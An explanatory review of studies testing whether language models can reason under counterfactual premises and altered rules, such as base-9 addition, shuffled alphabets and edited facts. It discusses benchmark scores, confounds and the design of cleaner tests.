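This result suggests that the failure after fine-tuning comes from how the models were taught, much like the failure to combine separately taught facts. Large models have presumably been trained on the right kind of examples, because the web is full of fiction, thought experiments and arguments about what would have happened if someone had lost a war. The small models applied the premise too often, whereas GPT-4o had most trouble when it needed to override its stored knowledge. Yamin and colleagues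 suggest that developers' efforts to make commercial models factual may make the models rely more on that knowledge.

Fine-tuning can still produce the small models' mistake in a larger one. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on irrelevant premises, though it raised GPT-4o's. Anyone who trains a model to respect hypothetical premises should therefore test it on premises it ought to ignore.

### Cats, cabbages and single words

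Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) used a version of this control in *Counterfactual reasoning*. They gave five models short passages such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with", and compared the probabilities of "cabbages" and "fish" as the next word. The models wrote nothing before this word, so the experiment tested them without a chain of thought.

With the vegetarian premise, all five models preferred "cabbages" more often than they did after a sentence saying that cats are carnivores. This looks like counterfactual reasoning, but the word "vegetarians" could have the same effect by association. To check, the researchers kept the premise and began the next sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" the right answer. The figures below come from their larger set of about 10,000 computer-generated items and show how often each model preferred the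 word that fits the premise, such as "cabbages":

| Model | No premise | Premise applies | Premise, then "In reality" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32% | 54% | 52% |
| BERT | 35% | 34% | 39% |
| RoBERTa | 47% | 61% | 57% |
| MPNet | 37% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-3 | 15% | 71% | 28% |

For the first four models, "In reality" made little difference. RoBERTa's preference for words like "cabbages" rose from 47% to 61% when the premise appeared and fell only to 57% when the passage returned to the real world. A single word in the premise had apparently caused most of the change. GPT-3's preference fell much further, from 71% to 28%.

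Even GPT-3 succeeded only partly. On a smaller set of hand-written items, its preference fell only from 69% to 56%. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger set may have been easier because its misleading words were further from the end of the passage. They also replaced "cats" with "pets" so that knowledge about cats couldn't help. After "If the pets were vegetarians", a sentence beginning "In fact" should end with "fish", because the wording implies that the pets are not vegetarians. After "Because the pets are vegetarians", it should end with "cabbages". On the large set, GPT-3 chose the "fish" type of ending 48% of the time in the first case and 32% in the second, so the wording affected its choice, but in the first case it still often chose the ending that fits "vegetarians".

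These models are now several generations old, and their scores are not evidence about current ones. The most durable finding is that, across the test items, the more strongly a model preferred "fish" without a premise, the more strongly it tended to prefer "cabbages" with one. This is surprising because one would expect firm knowledge to be harder to override. Li and colleagues suggest that facts which appear often in training also appear more often in counterfactual sentences, so the model may have memorised some of the consequences.

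A question with a false premise may not be new to a model. Many people have written about what would have happened if Germany had won the Second World War, and a model could answer questions about it from what they wrote. The Eiffel Tower question has also been in a published paper since 2025. Premises that nobody has a reason to discuss, such as Lyon being in Japan, are safer.

### Changing the fact in the weights

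An experimenter can also change the fact inside the model instead of stating the change in the prompt. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) did this in *MQuAKE* with knowledge editing, a group of methods that alter a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. They then asked the edited model chained questions that depended on the new answer.

In one example, researchers edited a model so that it would name James Watt instead of Andrew Stanton as the creator of the film *WALL-E*, and Beijing as the headquarters of the University of Glasgow. The model then had to name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is based. The edits change the correct answer from Emeryville, California, where Stanton's employer Pixar is based, to Beijing, because Watt's employer was the University of Glasgow.

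Unlike an "if" question, this design gives the model no premise to copy from and no sign that the question is hypothetical, so the model can't misunderstand how far a hypothetical is meant to reach. The experimenter can also check the new fact separately, like any other hop.

Zhong and colleagues mainly tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used only chains whose individual facts it could already recall. After editing with a method called MEMIT, the model recalled 96% of the edited facts. But its accuracy on chained questions fell from 40.5% to 7.0%, even though it had to answer only one of three wordings of each question correctly.

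The drop from 40.5% to 7.0% probably overstates the damage to the model's ability to chain facts. Some of the original score may have come from shortcuts, such as a direct link between *WALL-E* and Emeryville, which leads to a wrong answer after the edits. The 7.0% is therefore a better measure of chaining with edited facts than the size of the drop.

Even so, it is poor evidence about hidden reasoning, because the edited model did little better with a chain of thought, scoring 11.8%. Under another editing method, ROME, it scored 7.4% when answering directly and 19.9% with a chain of thought. In the experiments with invented couples, by contrast, fine-tuned models could combine the facts once they were allowed to write out their reasoning. Zhong and colleagues conclude that editing hard-codes an answer into the weights without integrating it into the model's knowledge. Shi's later experiments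 support this reading, since a better representation of the new fact corrected many of the chained answers.

As in Shi's tests, a model can succeed by repeating the word it has just been taught, which is "Beijing" in the *WALL-E* example. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) addresses this by separating 240 MQuAKE questions in which the edited fact comes first from 359 in which it comes second. It also asks about the unedited fact in each chain, which, like moving Lyon instead of Paris, shows whether a change has affected facts it should have left alone.

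Researchers often apply the edits for all 3,000 questions in the standard subset at once, so one question's edit can change the answer to another. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that such conflicts made 998 of the 3,000 official answers wrong, and Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset later that year. The conflicts don't affect the 7.0% figure, which comes from applying each question's edits separately.

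Keeping the new facts outside the weights works much better. MeLLo, a method from the same paper, has the model split the question into parts, answer each part, and check each answer against a list of edited facts. GPT-J scored 38.9% this way, over three times its score with MEMIT and a chain of thought. So GPT-J could follow many of the altered chains when it saw the new facts while working through the parts. But the model writes out every intermediate answer under MeLLo, so the improvement is not evidence of what it can do without writing out the steps.

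Giving a model new facts doesn't always stop it from using old ones. *MIRAGE* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,639 questions that place a false fact in the middle of a chain, much as the yen question does, and supplied the new facts through a search system. When a new fact conflicted with what a model had learned, the most common failure was to answer from memory. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 2, were already old by 2026.

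### Newer models

Tests on more recent models show that altered facts still cause errors. However, these tests measure slightly different things, and none isolates latent reasoning. They also didn't include GPT-6 Astra, which correctly answered every question in a causal reasoning set without a chain of thought.

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to everyday "what if" questions. It asked six models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.4 graded their long answers on whether they stuck to the premise and explained each consequence. GPT-5.5 came first with 65 points out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59. GPT-5.5 may have benefited from a grader in the same model family.

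The researchers also looked for premise drift, in which an answer departs from the premise it is supposed to explore. Among answers that scored below 60, they found it in 15% of GPT-5.5's, 30% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 39% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The rate among all answers could be much lower, since these figures exclude higher-scoring answers. The models had thousands of tokens in which to keep track of the premise, so a lack of space to reason can't explain the drift.

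Other researchers replace every fact in a chain with an invented one and supply the replacements in the prompt. In *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 59% with the real facts to 51% with the invented ones. Without the supporting text, the model answered no questions correctly, so stored knowledge was no help. The test is therefore good at excluding memory but unsuitable for the question about the Eiffel Tower, which a model can answer only by combining the premise with something it remembers.

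Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested in *MemoReason* whether the lower score comes from models falling back on the real answer. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten fictitious versions of every text by replacing the names, numbers and dates. Hand-written rules kept each version consistent. For example, the numbers of dead and injured still added up to the total. Because the questions and the structure of the text stayed the same, any change in accuracy should come from the unfamiliar content.

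All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text. The largest drop for any question type was 15.7 percentage points. Yet when a model got a fictitious version wrong, it rarely gave the answer that was correct for the real one. Familiar names seem to make a text easier to reason about, even when the model isn't recalling the answer.

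Tighidet and colleagues could see this only because they recorded which wrong answers the models gave. Wrong answers to the yen question can be checked the same way. If the question moves Paris to Japan and a model answers "euro", it has probably still placed the tower in France. A model that answers "won" may have applied the premise but failed to recall Japan's currency.

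## Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Moving Paris to Japan changes a single fact. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of whole tasks, such as addition, chess and programming. They describe a task as a function of an input and a set of assumed conditions, which they call a world:

answer = f(input, world)

When the task is addition, the input is two numbers, and the world includes the convention that numbers are in base 10. People seldom mention this convention because nearly everyone shares it. Most tests change the input and keep the world fixed. Wu and colleagues changed the world but kept the procedure, so only the answers differ. A model that has learned a general procedure should score about as well in the changed world as in the usual one, whereas a model that has memorised the usual answers should do much worse.

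### Addition in base 9

Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so nine is written as 10 and eighty-one as 100. When 27 and 62 are added in base 9, the right-hand column is seven plus two, which makes nine, so the last digit is 0 and 1 is carried. The next column is two plus six plus the carried one, which is nine again, so the answer is 100. In base 10, the answer would be 89.

The tempting wrong answer here is 89. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a model that answers 89 must have ignored the base.

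Sums that have the same answer in base 9 and base 10 can't show whether a model is adding in base 9. For example, 12 + 34 is 46 in both bases because neither column reaches nine. About a quarter of pairs of two-digit base-9 numbers are like this, so a model that ignored the base would still score about 24% on a random set. An early version of Claude got 99.8% right in base 10 but only 0.2% in base 9, so Wu and colleagues evidently avoided such sums.

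GPT-4's scores on 1,000 two-digit sums in each base were:

| Base | Without a chain of thought | With a chain of thought | With a chain of thought and 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82% | 60% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23% | 39% | 88% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38% | 57% | 87% |
| 16 | 63% | 74% | 89% |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. How often a rule appears in the training text seems to matter more than how close it is to the usual one.

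The 82% in base 8 is fairly good evidence of hidden reasoning. Few texts list sums in base 8, and a lucky guess would almost never be right, so GPT-4 probably worked out most of these answers. However, the first two conditions differed only in the phrase "Let's think step by step", and GPT-4 may have written some of its working even without it. The 23% in base 9 is harder to interpret.

### Eleven tasks

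Wu and colleagues made altered versions of eleven tasks. These are GPT-4's scores on six of them, with the usual rule first in each pair:

| Task | New rule | Without a chain of thought | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a program's output | Lists are numbered from 1, not 0 | 58% → 19% | 74% → 25% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 94% → 74% | 99% → 83% |
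| Give objects' coordinates from compass directions | North and south swap | 79% → 57% | 98% → 71% |
| Name a note in a famous tune | The tune is in another key | 48% → 20% | 64% → 45% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 74% → 50% | 88% → 54% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | The rule for one attribute changes | 100% → 21% | 100% → 61% |

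The other tasks were addition, writing programs, finding the subject and verb of a sentence whose words are in a different order, drawing objects upside down or sideways, and fingering chords on a guitar or ukulele with an unusual tuning. GPT-4 did worse on all of them under the new rules.

A chain of thought helped a great deal with SET, but the gap for chess grew from 24 to 34 percentage points. The model still struggled when it could write out its reasoning, so limited room for silent computation can't fully explain the drops in performance.

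A model that fails under an unfamiliar rule might simply have misunderstood the rule. Wu and colleagues tested for this by asking a much easier question under the same rule, and they call this test a counterfactual comprehension check. For base 9, they asked which number comes next (after 18 comes 20). For programming, they asked for item 4 of a short string such as "qrstu", which is "t" when counting from 1 and "u" in ordinary Python. For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start.

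GPT-4 passed the base-9 check 90% of the time and the chess check every time. It could identify where the pieces stood, but its judgements about openings were no better than chance. Claude passed the base-9 check only 47.5% of the time, so its near-zero score on the sums may only mean that it did not understand base 9. Even a model that states a rule correctly when that is the whole question may stop applying it partway through a longer problem.

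### Recitation or lack of practice?

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have some general ability but often rely on narrow procedures that don't transfer to new conditions. The main objection is that a new rule can make a task harder, or at least less familiar, for anyone. Most people who add well in base 10 would slow down and make mistakes in base 9, but this wouldn't show that they had been reciting memorized answers in base 10.

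The researchers accept part of this. Base 11 requires an extra digit, and base-9 sums tend to be longer. A musician asked for a note in an unusual key may recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. The researchers did not test people, but they suspect people would do worse under time pressure and catch up given enough time.

The worked examples support the objection more than Wu and colleagues allow. In base 9, sixteen examples raised GPT-4's score from 39% to 88% without changing its weights, so the model could already carry out most of the procedure once the prompt had shown it how. The gap disappeared in base 8, although, as Wu and colleagues emphasise, it did not fully close in base 9.

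It is also unclear what GPT-4 could have been reciting. A large model could memorise the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers in base 10. But GPT-4 with a chain of thought also added four-digit numbers correctly 83% of the time, and there are 81 million pairs of those, so it must have had a procedure. That procedure may have been specific to base 10, with facts such as "seven plus five is two, carry one" built in.

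A model that works out a carry without writing it down and uses it in the next column is making an inference in the operational sense, even if its method works only in base 10. Such a model would fail in base 9, so a lower score under a new rule shows that the skill is narrow, but not that the model skipped the intermediate steps under the familiar rule. Success under the new rule is more informative, because memorised answers can't easily produce it.

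### Letters in the wrong order

The same disagreement lasted for years over puzzles called letter-string analogies. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most of these puzzles.

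In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) repeated the test with made-up alphabets. In some they moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and in others they replaced the letters with symbols. Every prompt included the full alphabet. They gave the puzzles to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without a chain of thought, and to 263 people, who did 14 each.

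On the simplest puzzles, people scored an average of 75% across all the alphabets, while GPT-3 scored 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with familiar and unfamiliar alphabets, but the models did much worse with unfamiliar ones. In a comprehension check, however, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time. On harder puzzles, such as applying the same change to i i j j k k l l, people scored 36% and GPT-4 27%, a much smaller gap.

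Moving only two letters of the alphabet makes a weak test because, as with 12 + 34, the answer can be the same under the old and new rules. If b and u swap places, i j k l still changes to i j k m, so a model that ignores the new alphabet gets the puzzle right.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that the new alphabets test counting as well as analogy. They used a thoroughly shuffled alphabet from *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023), an earlier challenge to their work. It contains the runs k w b f z t and q a h v g m. In one puzzle, q a h v changes to q a h m. The last letter moves two places along this alphabet, so k w b f should change to k w b t.

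GPT-4 solved 21.7% of these puzzles when it had to give only the answer. It did somewhat better with a chain of thought, but still worse than people. When it could also write and run code, which it used to look up each letter's position, its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of 196 human participants. A version of the model that could run code scored 22.5% when told not to, so the improvement came from using code.

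Webb and colleagues also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, for distances from −2 to 2. It was right 10.8% of the time, while guessing at random among the five distances would be right 20% of the time. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, they describe a type of puzzle that GPT-4 got wrong nine times out of ten even with code available. In those nine cases, it did not use code to measure the distance in the example and assumed it was one instead of two.

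Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They argue that a solver only needs to understand what "next" means in the alphabet on the page, and doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. They also note that code helped less with sorting letters or repairing a faulty sequence, where positions are less useful.

Both sides have a point. GPT-4 passed Lewis and Mitchell's check without counting anything, but the check specified which relation to use. In an analogy, the model has to infer from an example whether the last letter moved one place or two, and GPT-4 was very bad at measuring such distances. So it may have understood "next" but failed to see that the puzzle used "next but one". This explanation is weaker for puzzles where the letter moves only one place.

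The human baselines don't settle the matter either. Lewis and Mitchell expected their participants to take 20 to 30 minutes, or up to about two minutes per puzzle, with the alphabet in view, while GPT-4 had to answer at once. People who can check each letter are closer to a model with a chain of thought or code than to one without.

On hidden reasoning, the two teams largely agree. Running code, like writing a chain of thought, moves the intermediate results outside the model. GPT-4 could work out what to compute, but it could not reliably do the computation internally.

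### Translating the task back

A model can also get the right answer under a new rule by working under the familiar one. To add 66 and 50 in base 7, for example, it could convert the numbers to base 10, add 48 and 35 to get 83, and convert the result back to 146 in base 7.

Wu and colleagues worry about this most where the altered problem is easy to translate back into the original. Suppose a model has memorised a logic problem about dogs and its answer. If the experimenter replaces "dogs" with "headphones" to make the premises false, the model can change the word back and recall the answer. They suspect that this partly explains why scores on the altered logic problems were fairly high. In the drawing task, they banned commands that rotate a finished picture, since a model could otherwise draw a normal house and rotate it.

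Webb and colleagues defend translation by arguing that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them as familiar ones. Their defense seems right for arithmetic. A model that silently converted two numbers, added them and converted the sum back would have computed more intermediate results than one that added in base 7 directly. Its answer would be good evidence of hidden reasoning, though not of a general method of addition. The headphones problem is different because the model may already have learned the answer to the translated version, in which case it needs no logic.

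Long numbers would help distinguish adding directly in base 7 from converting to base 10 first. Adding two 20-digit base-7 numbers column by column only takes more of the same small steps, but converting them to base 10 requires multiplying very large numbers. A model whose accuracy falls sharply as the numbers get longer in base 7, but not in base 10, is probably converting.

### Comparing a new rule with a new wording

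Changing a rule also changes the words of the prompt, and a model may react to the words alone. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 919 medical questions about individual patients. The model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when the patient's gender was swapped and 14.1% of the time when a sentence was merely paraphrased, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Without the paraphrase comparison, the first figure would have looked like sensitivity to gender.

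They therefore recommend comparing any meaningful edit with a neutral one that changes about as many tokens. They made this comparison for an earlier study, which had concluded that models' medical advice depends on a patient's gender and style of writing, and only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. However, they still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

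Here is an invented example for a test with a new rule, using 200 different problems in each condition:

| Prompt | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Usual rule, usual wording | 180 (90%) |
| Usual rule, unfamiliar wording | 156 (78%) |
| New rule, unfamiliar wording | 140 (70%) |

Changing only the wording (middle row) lowers the model's accuracy by 12 percentage points, and adding the new rule lowers it by another 8. Without the middle row, the full 20-point drop would seem to come from the rule. With 200 problems per row, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point drop runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the rule may have had no effect.

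GPT-4 fell from 100% to 23% in base 9, and the wording of the prompt can't explain the drop. Wu and colleagues stated the assumed conditions in both versions, so little changed except the number of the base. Their SET result is less secure because the altered prompt also included a notice that the rules were different and a longer explanation of them. A better control would explain the ordinary rules at the same length. Lewis and Mitchell used a similar control, printing the alphabet in the prompt even when it was in its usual order.

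Rewording a prompt can even reverse a result. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which players change the rules during play. Under the rule "Wall is You", for instance, the player controls the walls. The score was the probability of a next word that fits the new rule minus the probability of one that fits the object's usual role. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored −0.18 when the prompt was in English and +0.29 when the same rules were written as computer code.

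The test used no chain of thought, so the results show that the model could apply the rules silently in one format but not the other. Xu, Yin and colleagues think that English words like "wall" bring up associations that code suppresses. In English, the 70-billion-parameter model relied more on its old associations than the 8-billion-parameter one, so a larger model isn't always better at ignoring them.

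### Does the gap persist?

The 2023 scores are out of date. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, had nearly closed the gap on some tasks. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) compared common versions of simple tasks with rare ones, such as sorting words into reverse alphabetical order. On a task with acronyms, o1 scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one. But on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, o1 still did worse on the rare version when the text was less predictable. It also wrote more tokens for the rare versions of both tasks, so a rare version could take more work even when the scores were nearly equal.

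Smaller models still showed a large gap a year later. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the problems' rules contradicted what it had learned, and a 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Both models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and could write out their reasoning.

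The best models now have little trouble with the shuffled alphabet. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 puzzles each. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the puzzles with a distance of one and 97% of those with a distance of two, while GLM-5.3 solved 59% and 30%. People in the study by Webb and colleagues had solved 51.5% of the puzzles with a distance of two.

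Long and colleagues did not test the ordinary alphabet, so they can't say how much the shuffled one lowered GLM-5.3's score. It can't have lowered GPT-5.4's score by more than about 3 points, because no score can exceed 100%. But the shuffled alphabet has been public since 2023, so it may have been in GPT-5.4's training data. Webb and colleagues had the same concern about GPT-4, so they made a second alphabet and got nearly identical scores. Nobody has repeated that check for GPT-5.4.

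GPT-5.4 also reasoned before answering. At low reasoning effort, it solved 89% of the puzzles with a distance of one, 10 percentage points fewer than at high effort. These scores show that a strong model can follow an unfamiliar rule when it reasons before answering, but not how well it could do so without writing out its reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on a short cipher without a chain of thought, which suggests that applying unfamiliar rules is still difficult without one. But a cipher may take too many steps, so base-9 addition would be a cleaner test. Astra would have to answer immediately, and the prompts would be the same except for the base. If it scored close to 100% in base 10 but far lower in base 9, its method of adding without a chain of thought would probably be specific to base 10.

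## Questions asking which cause would not have produced a result

An exclusion question gives a result and several possible causes, and asks which cause would *not* have produced it. To answer by inference, a model has to work out what each cause would have produced and pick the one with a different result. Association seems to favour the cause that most often appears with the given result instead. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) offers some evidence for this, as it found that models judging whether one statement explained another relied on how similar the two were in meaning.

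Questions of this form are a weaker test of hidden reasoning than they appear, because the tempting answer, which should be wrong, is often right.

### The odd one out

A question of this type might ask which of rain, a sprinkler, dew or drought would not have wet the lawn. A model that missed the word "not" would probably answer "rain", so the question can detect that mistake. But a model that notices "not" can answer without working out what each option would cause, by ranking the four by how strongly they are associated with wet lawns and picking the lowest. If this ranking gives the right answer as often as inference does, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of reasoning.

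This question format has a built-in shortcut. All the options but one produce the result, and causes tend to appear in text about their results, so the right answer is usually the option least associated with the result.

Making the other options less related to the result doesn't help, because they can become correct answers too. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives the example of "Which of these is not part of an atom?", whose intended answer was "isotope". When the wrong options, "proton", "nucleus" and "electron", were replaced with Paris, Seoul and Tokyo, the question no longer had a single answer, since no city is part of an atom either.

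Some older tests made the shortcut very easy. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) includes a question about what the Eden Roc Renaissance Hotel Miami Beach is not, with the choices "hotel" and "download". A model can pick "download" without knowing anything about the hotel.

### Adding a lure

In a better question, the option least associated with the output is a wrong answer. For example, suppose a rule gives the remainder when a number is divided by 5, and the output was 2. Which of 7, 12, 32 and 23 would not have produced it?

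The answer is 23, which leaves a remainder of 3. The lure is 7, which looks like the odd one out because it is the only number with one digit and the only one without a 2. A model that picks the option least associated with the output will choose 7.

Changing only the rule makes a second question from the same four numbers. If the rule counts the digits in a number and the output was 2, the answer is 7, because it has only one digit.

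| How the model answers | Lawn (drought) | Remainder (23) | Number of digits (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses "not" and picks a close associate | rain, wrong | 12 or 32, wrong | 12 or 32, wrong |
| Picks the least associated option | drought, right | 7, wrong | 7, right |
| Traces each option | drought, right | 23, right | 7, right |

A model should get credit only if it answers both number questions correctly. Random guessing gets both right one time in sixteen, and always choosing the odd one out never gets both right.

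Another advantage of rules over everyday causes is that a program can check that exactly one option fails. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a large set of graduate-level questions, excludes "which is not" questions because their wrong options often fit as well.

Lures also work in questions that depend on stored knowledge. Suppose a rule maps a person to the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in their birth year, and the output was the United States. Which of Scarlett Johansson, Zendaya, Prince Harry and Miley Cyrus would not have produced it? The answer is Cyrus. Prince Harry is the lure, because he looks like the odd one out among American entertainers. But he and Johansson were born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, and Zendaya was born in 1996, when Atlanta did.

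However, a model that missed the word "not" could also get this right. It would look for someone associated with the United States, and Cyrus is one of three obvious candidates, so a lure that defeats one shortcut can help a model that takes another. The remedy is to ask a positive version as well, such as which of the four would have produced Spain. The answer is still Cyrus and requires the same kind of lookup, but the question has no "not" to miss, and Cyrus has no obvious association with Spain.

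Even a well-made exclusion question is a poor measure of how long a chain a model can follow, because the model can trace all four candidates at the same time, much as it can look up two numbers at once before adding them. The Olympics question involves eight lookups, but at most two have to happen in sequence, followed by a comparison.

No published experiment appears to test language models directly on questions with the wording "would not have produced". Researchers have studied negated questions and counterfactual questions about causes, but many of the counterfactual questions ask something different.

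### Three questions that sound alike

Suppose it rained on a lawn last night and the sprinkler also ran. Someone could ask three questions about causes that are easy to confuse:

- **Which input would fail to give this output?** This is the exclusion question. Rain alone would wet a lawn, and so would a sprinkler, so neither is the answer. What actually happened last night doesn't matter.
- **Without which event would the result not have occurred?** This depends on what else happened. The sprinkler would have wet the lawn without the rain, and the rain would have wet it without the sprinkler, so neither event was necessary.
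- **What would have happened in this same case if something had been different?** Suppose we know that the sprinkler ran but not whether it rained. To say whether the lawn would have stayed dry without the sprinkler, we have to infer the weather from what we can see. If the street is wet too, it probably rained, and the lawn would have been wet anyway.

A question such as "Which of last night's events would not have produced the wet lawn?" can be read in two ways. One reader might say that both events were capable of wetting the lawn, and another that neither made a difference. A fixed rule with separate inputs avoids the ambiguity.

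Small changes in grammar can also change the meaning of a question about a particular case. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues use a standard example from philosophy. If Oswald *did not* shoot Kennedy, someone else did, because we know that Kennedy was shot. But if Oswald *had not* shot Kennedy, Kennedy would have lived, assuming that Oswald acted alone. In the first case we hold the death fixed and revise our view of who was responsible, while in the second we hold the background fixed, including the absence of another gunman, and work out what would have followed. A model that treats the second sentence like the first looks for an explanation that fits the new fact instead of tracing the effects of the change.

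### Infer, intervene, predict

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, divided reasoning about what would have happened in the same case into three steps: infer the hidden conditions from what was observed, change one thing, and predict the result. A short program from Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, shows how they work. It takes a number x and also uses a hidden whole number r, between 2 and 8:

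```
if x > 15:
    if r < 5:
        result = x + r
    else:
        result = r * x
else:
    result = r - x
```

Suppose the program ran with x = 16 and returned 19. What would it have returned in the same run if x had been 10?

1. **Infer.** Since 16 is greater than 15, the result was either 16 + r or 16 × r. No whole number times 16 makes 19, so r was 3.
2. **Intervene.** Change x to 10 but keep r at 3.
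3. **Predict.** Since 10 is not greater than 15, the result is 3 − 10, or −7.

If the question includes the fact that r was 3, the model doesn't have to infer r and only has to run the program again with a new x. This is an interventional question. Vashishtha and colleagues argue that many tests described as counterfactual are really interventional, including the base-9 addition used by Wu and colleagues. By the same standard, the questions that move Paris to Japan and the exclusion question about remainders are also interventional. None of these requires the model to infer a hidden condition from a result.

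Those tests can still detect hidden reasoning, but a model's success on them is not evidence that it can reason backwards from a result to its cause.

Vashishtha and colleagues measured the difference by asking about each program twice, once with the number hidden (the counterfactual version) and once with it revealed (the interventional version). Strong models of the time, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, were 25–40% less accurate on the counterfactual version. On short counterfactual programs, o4-mini listed exactly the right answers 76% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 61% and GPT-4o 26%. When the programs had three hidden numbers, o4-mini's score fell to 42%.

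All of these models were instructed to reason step by step in writing, so the results don't measure latent reasoning. They do suggest that inferring a hidden condition is difficult even with a chain of thought, and it is unlikely to be easier without one.

Part of the drop may come from how the researchers scored the answers. Sometimes several hidden numbers fit what was observed. Suppose the program above returned only the remainder after dividing its result by 5. With x = 16, an output of 3 could mean that r was 2 (because 16 + 2 = 18) or 8 (because 16 × 8 = 128). If x had been 17, the output would have been 4 or 1, respectively. A model that gives only one of these answers has done much of the right reasoning but gets no credit under exact-match scoring. The researchers also report scores with partial credit, which raise o4-mini's result on the short programs from 76% to 91%.

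The counterfactual version also requires all the work of the interventional one, plus the inference, so we should expect some drop in performance from the extra work alone.

### A hidden fee that nobody needs to find

The researchers also wrote word problems with hidden values. In one, catering trays cost $68 each before a 14% discount, plus an unknown service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88 with the discount and fees included, and the task was to find what eleven would have cost.

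The intended solution starts by finding the fee. Six trays cost $408 before the discount and $350.88 after it, which leaves $3 in fees, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would then cost $643.28 plus $5.50 in fees, or $648.78.

But a model can get the answer without inferring the fee. Every part of the bill is proportional to the number of trays, so dividing $353.88 by 6 and multiplying by 11 also gives $648.78. This shortcut fails on other problems in the set that have a flat fee. If the $3 had been a single charge for the whole order, the answer would have been $646.28. A test of the inference step should use only flat fees as hidden values.

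When the hidden value was no longer in the question, GPT-4o fell from 93% to 69% on word problems, while a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model fell only from 80% to 73%. It would be useful to know how much of the remaining success came from problems that simple proportion can solve.

Vashishtha and colleagues also examined the models' errors in the programming tasks. Some models picked an arbitrary value for the hidden number, such as 3, and treated it as known. Others split the problem into needless cases or tried every possible value in turn. The researchers count trying every value as a failure of planning, which seems harsh, because trying all seven values of r in the program above is a slow but valid way to infer which one fits.

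Two training methods improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the type of program it was trained on, but only reinforcement learning also improved it on a new type. The researchers trained the model on programs with simple conditions and then tested it on programs with loops, which that training had not included. Its exact-match score on the programs with loops was 3.3% before training. The score fell to 2.1% when the model was trained to copy a stronger model's worked solutions, and rose to 8.1% with reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers. On programs with simple conditions, both methods raised the score from 14% to about 60% or more.

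### Nonsense names

When a test uses real causes, a model can rely on what it has read about them. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, AAAI 2026) avoids this by giving all the events invented names, such as Ziklo. Each of its 1,200 questions describes how five to nine events cause one another, then asks whether the last event would occur if an earlier one did not. The answers are split evenly between "yes" and "no".

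*FLEx* (2026) reproduces one of these questions along with a model's wrong answer. In the question, Blorn causes Fizo, and either Fizo or Blorn causes Plim, which leads through two more events to Jext. Given that Plim occurred, the model had to say whether Jext would have occurred without Fizo.

The correct answer is yes. Plim occurred, so Fizo or Blorn must have occurred. The only stated cause of Fizo is Blorn, so Blorn must have occurred in either case, and it can cause Plim without Fizo. The model instead reasoned that Blorn would cause Fizo, so Fizo would still occur, which undoes the change it was supposed to make. It then concluded that Jext would still occur, but gave "no" as its final answer.

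With a standard prompt, most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o got 52.8% and DeepSeek-V3 51.9%, but Gemini 1.5 Flash got 68.0%. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. The prompt contained no instructions about reasoning, so models may have used chain-of-thought for some of these answers.

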